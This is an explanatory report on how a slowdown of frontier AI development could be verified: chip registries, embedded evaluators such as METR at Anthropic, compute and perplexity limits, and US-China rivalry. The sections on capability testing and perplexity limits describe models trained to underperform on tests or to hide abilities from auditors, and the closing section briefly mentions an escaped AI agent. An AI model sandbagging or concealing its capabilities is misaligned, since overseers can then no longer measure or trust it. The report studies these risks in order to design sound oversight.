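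A registry that records the owner and location of every advanced chip could provide some evidence that rivals have slowed. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample. If a developer had secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. This check would miss chips that never entered the registry, so chipmakers would have to register every advanced chip at the factory.

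A trusted server can check a chip's location automatically. It sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. In 2025, Nvidia developed location software that customers can choose to install. The Chip Security bill would require location checks for exported chips. According to Mowshowitz, it is one of three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass in November. These checks are useful against smuggling, but they would not catch a developer that broke a pause in its own declared data centre.

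Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Anthropic rents some of its compute from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, so one of its rivals already has part of this information. In January 2024 the American government proposed requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report their large training runs, but it did not finalise the rule before the administration changed a year later. Such rules also provide little information about developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta.

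Electricity meters can show within hours that a site's chips have gone idle. But a developer that pauses training will usually use the chips to serve customers instead, so the site's power use will hardly change. Large training runs can make demand rise and fall sharply as thousands of chips stop together to exchange results. Operators try to smooth out these swings to protect their equipment and the grid, which also removes this sign of training.

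Better hardware might eventually let inspectors check a workload without reading the model or its data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. A monitoring device might record a random sample of the traffic between chips, and inspectors could then rerun that part of the declared job in a sealed facility to see whether the results matched. Much of this technology still has to be built and tested against determined cheats.

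### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions, talk to staff and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Embedded evaluation is therefore the only one of the five checks that could distinguish a real slowdown from a change in what a developer chooses to report.

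METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was the first to try inspection at length. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Between August 12 and October 29, they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staff numbers and AI use.

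METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. If Anthropic had promised to slow from twice the old rate to one and a half times, eleven weeks of inside access might not have been enough to tell whether it had. Specific actions should be much easier to verify. For example, evaluators could check job records to see whether a training run had begun before an agreed date.

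METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week after the work ended, but the report says Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Evaluators could report in the same way on whether a developer had kept to an agreed pace, but rivals would have to trust their conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

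Evaluators and developers can also disagree about whether a developer has crossed a line. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If crossing a threshold is meant to trigger a slowdown, an agreement has to specify who decides whether it has been crossed.

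Gyges (2026) doubts that METR could stand up to Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the group is too small, has close social ties to the developers' staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties, and an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. But Gyges wrote before METR published its findings, and the early warning disagreement suggests that METR's staff are willing to contradict Anthropic in public. METR also took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can end an inspection whenever it likes could do so just before it starts to cheat. A law could fix this, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of any federal AI legislation.

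Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It has also hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but a team that exists because of Anthropic's business may still be reluctant to lose it. Anthropic concedes that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, nor a settled way to fund them.

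Developers could rely on one another's restraint only if they all had evaluators with comparable access. OpenAI has begun a pilot with another evaluator, according to a notice above Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The White House accord commits all five American frontier developers to outside evaluation but does not require them to let evaluators monitor the pace of research.

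### When a small training run is enough

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and some took much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He warned that progress could speed up further, even without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

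A fixed limit on training compute constrains capability less as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be trained within a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> about 13 months from now. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to halve the limit every eight months. They would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, while each kept its best ones secret.

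McCandlish said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. This would cover more models, but training runs of that size are much easier to hide. About 3,200 chips could finish one in 90 days, using less than half a percent of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre. A developer could also split a run between sites, which would slow it somewhat, or test new ideas in many experiments that each stay far below the limit.

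This worries people who had hoped that monitoring large clusters would be enough. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that some plans would let developers publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, clusters that nobody watches may already be big enough. A reader replied that the disclosure covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, probably took more operations. If so, a compute limit could still hold back the most capable models for a time.

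Training has also become harder to distinguish from serving customers. Laws that rely on compute thresholds mostly assume that developers make models more capable through larger pretraining runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, the model produces huge numbers of trial answers. To anyone outside the data centre, this looks much like answering customers' questions.

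### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

Developers could cap the share of their total compute that goes into making models more capable, instead of capping each run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and uses 51 percent to serve customers. Splitting a project into many small runs would not help a developer evade this limit, because every run counts towards the total.

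Each company would keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would list the type of work, the user, the model and data involved, the type of chip and the hours used. Auditors would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the entries into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the total for each. Rivals would learn how a company divides its compute, but not what its experiments were. Dean and Larsen suggest using the same records to verify a deployment lag such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, since they would show whether anyone used a new model for research before the wait ended.

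Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version. Staff could label capabilities research as safety work or record it as a customer's request. Some customers pay for a service that stores none of their data, so auditors would struggle to confirm what the chips serving them were doing. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

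If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 20 percent might be using 26 percent, which is still far below 66. But 6 percent of a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 chips, enough for the run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the first example. Auditing of this quality could therefore show that a developer had slowed overall, but it could not rule out a secret frontier model.

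The cap would also have to fall over time. Under a constant 20 percent cap, a company whose total compute grows 2.5-fold a year would return to its original amount of capabilities research after about 16 months. A company that left the agreement could also switch its chips back to research immediately, so rivals would need to notice very quickly.

### Testing capability directly

Limits on compute only indirectly limit what models can do, so an agreement could test models' capabilities instead. A capability limit accounts for gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and hidden chips, provided inspectors can access the model. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, so it can compare models and separate the effects of better software from those of more compute.

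METR used Anthropic's version of this index to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. Companies with money at stake would argue over each of these choices.

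Tests also come late, because inspectors need a model to test. A model may score below its true ability if its developer has not given it the right tools or has trained it to underperform. Tests are probably more useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release than for proving that its developer has slowed down.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on November 22, 2026. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. If p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, and its perplexity is e to the power of the loss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were picking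 at random from four options.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for its newest models. These must be losses rather than perplexities, since perplexity cannot fall below 1.

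Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if the developer uses no more chips. Reporting perplexity also reveals less than listing experiments would, though Pachocki acknowledged that it gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and disclosed that most of the company's frontier models had taken no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a complete pacing regime would have to make up for loss's drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend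 on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

A measure of pretraining alone can miss much of a developer's progress, as OpenAI's own data show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through later stages of training, which a limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed.

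Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity gained capability 52 percent as fast as the best such models did overall (95 percent range 35 to 75 percent). By that estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models, and developers would probably put more effort into other methods if pretraining were capped.

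Developers might also game a limit on pre-training perplexity by making their models look worse than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives such text zero probability. Subtler tricks would be harder to spot. If a model with a loss of 0.80 gave one token in every hundred a probability about three million times too low, its average loss would rise to 0.95, although it might be just as useful for nearly every task. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to recover hidden abilities.

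Perplexity scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every model on the same text. They are more concerned that developers would keep working on better pretraining algorithms without using them. If the limit ended or one developer broke it, models could catch up very quickly. They still favour a perplexity limit with an independent referee, since it would gain time and could be tightened later, but they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

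OpenAI's graph includes an internal model more advanced than GPT-6.2, so competitors learned about the company's progress before any release, which they could not have learned from outside checks. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind. No outsider has audited either set of figures, and neither company promised to stay above a particular score.

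## What about rivals outside the agreement?

Inspectors can check only the companies and countries that let them in. The most common objection to restraint is that if American developers slow down, China or anyone else who has not signed the agreement will take the lead. Leavy (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Lawfare quotes leading senators from both American parties who fear falling behind China.

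If American developers slow down, a Chinese developer could reach superintelligence first. If that developer is less careful than the Americans would have been, a loss of control becomes more likely. Even if it keeps control, China's government could gain a military advantage that democracies cannot reverse. The slowdown would then have made nobody safer, and the Americans might not find out until it was too late to recover.

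Amodei accepts much of this argument, although he wants a slower pace. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argued in a September essay that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. Amodei expects those projects to take risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided disaster, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

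A country with a three-month lead can pause for three months, or go at half its rival's speed for six, before the rival catches up. Either way, it gives up three months of progress. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. If democracies' lead is shorter than that, they can gain that much time only by widening it or by persuading China to slow down too.

### How long is the lead?

Most estimates of how far rivals trail compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon did not sign the White House accord, so the outsiders include at least one American company.

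The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader depends on when it is measured. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, the gap was 12 points on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). The new model scored 55 against the leader's 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models, the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

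The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's general figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap over several years with one fixed set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

All these figures compare released models. Both sides may have better unreleased ones, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. Bauschard adds that a lead in models is not the same as a military lead. A country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained people to turn a better model into better drones.

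A lead of three to seven months is well short of a year, but it would still allow a much longer delay than Anthropic's six weeks. The AI Futures Project gives a longer estimate, that China would need about 12 months to catch up if the American frontier halted. Both estimates could be right, because a halt would leave followers with nothing new to copy, which could slow them down.

### Chips, copying and theft

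American export controls aim to preserve the lead by keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to these chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up (Chhabra, 2025). In November 2026 the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips.

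Those domestic chips are scarce. An analysis cited by Anthropic and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* predicts that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese developers can also rent American chips abroad. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users.

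Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that compute is America's real advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, the American developer's research might be 1.9 times as fast. It could match its counterpart's speed with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. On this view, Amodei's limit applies only when American developers go more slowly than Chinese ones.

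Released models suggest a smaller advantage. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, the gap should have been growing, but 佘 reports that Kimi K3, released in the summer, cut it from more than a year to about four months. Something seems to be offsetting the chip shortage, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points to efficient algorithms and engineering, which the shortage encouraged.

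Another explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to an original architecture. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, although Moonshot could have found ways around them or used answers it had already collected.

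If followers do rely on copying, a slower frontier slows them down too. Suppose that American developers and a Chinese rival are equally fast, and that half of the rival's progress depends on American progress. If the American developers halve their speed, the rival slows to three quarters of its old speed. A three-month lead then lasts 12 months, instead of the six it would last if the rival didn't slow down, and American developers can give up six months of progress instead of three. *America First* raises this possibility and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model depends on American releases, which nobody seems to have estimated well.

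A rival that stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would gain months of progress at once. Parrack warns that American developers are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. That weakens the case for racing, because moving faster would also give the thief a better model to steal. If developers used a slowdown to improve security, they could preserve more of their lead than they lost by slowing down.

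### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues ask whether a moratorium could serve each state's interests. Their model has four variables: the gap in capability between two states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for each state, where C can be much greater than 1.

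Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions. These slow it down, but it can still win, and its AI is then safe.

In a simplified version, the winner takes everything (W = 1). If the two states are level, we assume that a lone racer wins 90 percent of the time. If one is ahead, we assume that it wins 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, 99 percent when only the laggard pauses, and 70 percent when only the leader pauses.

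| Cost of catastrophe C | Two level states |
|---|---|
| Below about 2 | Both race |
| About 2 to 22 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| Above about 22 | Both pause |

| Cost of catastrophe C | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|
| Below about 1 | Both race |
| About 1 to 4.6 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Above about 4.6 | Both pause |

When the cost of catastrophe is 3, the leader should pause even if it knows that the laggard will race. Its expected payoff is 0.57 from pausing and 0.36 from racing. Pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to 4.5 percent, because the laggard wins only three times in ten. This result counters the claim that a leader should never slow down alone. It holds only while the lead is long enough that the leader will probably still win after the delay, which is close to Amodei's condition.

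A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7 and the states are level, the two boundaries fall from about 2 and 22 to about 1.1 and 15. Roussel and colleagues also find that more uncertainty about the technology leaves more room for a pause, since neither state can be confident that it would win by sprinting.

The model assumes that a pause makes a state's AI completely safe, and that each state chooses only once. A state's choice also depends on how bad its government believes a catastrophe would be (C). The paper argues that fear is growing, and cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But Trump has compared such fears to hoaxes. If neither state is ahead, a government that sets C near zero will race in this model, however worried its rival or its own voters are.

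### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It models two players racing to deploy AGI, each deciding when to deploy. The main variables are the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first (V), the cost of deployment (I), the damage from a catastrophe (D), and the second player's payoff, which the paper sets at roughly zero. Under some conditions, both players race even though they expect to lose by doing so. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region".

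A one-step example shows why the region exists. Suppose that deployment costs 10 and carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, whoever goes first. The first player expects 0.8V − 10 − 0.2D, and the second expects −0.2D. Going first is therefore better than going second whenever V is above 12.5, but its expected result is positive only when V is above 12.5 + 0.25D. The suicide region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 if D is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 if D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe widens the region without reducing either player's incentive to go first.

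For the same reason, the paper predicts that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. It proposes two remedies. The first is to make a player that deploys unsafe AGI liable for 2D, the total damage to both sides. No court could impose such a penalty on a superpower, so this suits companies better than countries. The second is to share enough of the winner's gains with the loser that going first matters less. Governments could at least write that into a treaty.

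The two models disagree less than they seem to. In the tables above, a state that is level with a racing rival lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent by pausing. The damage from a catastrophe barely affects its decision, so C has to reach about 22 before it will pause alone. The suicide region goes further, assuming that the rival will deploy anyway and that its AI will be just as dangerous, so that pausing doesn't lower the risk at all. Those assumptions fit two level rivals on the last day of a race reasonably well, but they fit a leader poorly if its rival needs several more months. Whether China is an obstacle to an American slowdown therefore depends on how far behind it is, and on whether it would race even if America slowed down.

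### Treaties and conditional restraint

A treaty would deal with the objection if China signed it and both sides could check compliance. The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), notes that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone, and one signatory wrote that pacing would work only if it were international. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents international restraint as less promising than domestic regulation, but says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

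The terms would be hard to agree on even with good inspections. A common freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to ask for something in return, such as a share of the benefits or access to chips. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls would protect American developers if the talks failed, but it would also mean that China had to limit its pace while the United States kept far more compute.

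Without a treaty, American developers could slow down as long as outsiders stay a certain distance behind. Suppose they have a seven-month lead and progress at half China's speed until the lead falls to three months. If they could measure the lead perfectly, the slowdown would last eight months. If news of Chinese progress reached them four months late, the lead would be down to one month by the time they saw it fall to three.

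Announcing the condition in advance could reduce China's reason to race. If Chinese developers knew that the American developers would speed up again before being overtaken, they would gain little by sprinting. But the announcement would also give them a reason to hide their progress. Parrack lists other risks, including that China could pool its compute while American companies could not. If American compute were split evenly among five developers, each would have only 1.8 times the Chinese total.

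### Threatening data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a method that doesn't require a signed agreement. A state that saw a rival close to dominating AI could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack its data centres. If every state expected this response, none would gain by rushing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. In 2026, the AI Futures Project returned to the idea of threatening data centres.

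Such a threat deters only if both sides know where the line is and know that the other knows it. How close a rival is to superintelligence is a matter of judgement, as the early warning disagreement between METR and Anthropic showed, whereas a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable. A government watching from abroad could therefore strike too late, or attack a project that was far from succeeding.

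Large data centres are also becoming less suitable as targets. They are easy to find, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with amounts of compute that a much smaller site could supply. Threatening the biggest sites would encourage developers to disperse and hide their chips, which would make inspections harder. An attack would destroy equipment but not the knowledge of how to build the model, so it would delay development rather than end the race. It could also start a war between nuclear powers.

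A longer American lead gives developers more room to slow down, but it may also give China more reason to act before the lead becomes permanent, especially if nobody in Beijing believes the Americans will use the time for safety. FP Analytics warned in a 2025 report, cited by Bauschard, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

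### Where governments stand

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. It says they also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the White House confirmed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel could help stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

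Trump ruled out closer cooperation almost immediately. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Amodei reasons the opposite way, treating a lead as spare time that developers can use for safety.

Accounts of the November summit in Shenzhen are mixed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation and Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safeguards. The clearest commitment came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He also said that American developers had to keep their lead. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal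 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips is unresolved and that another meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the most important outsiders. But the announced topics do not include a limit on the speed of AI development. Trump would also have to accept international rules that he has so far resisted.
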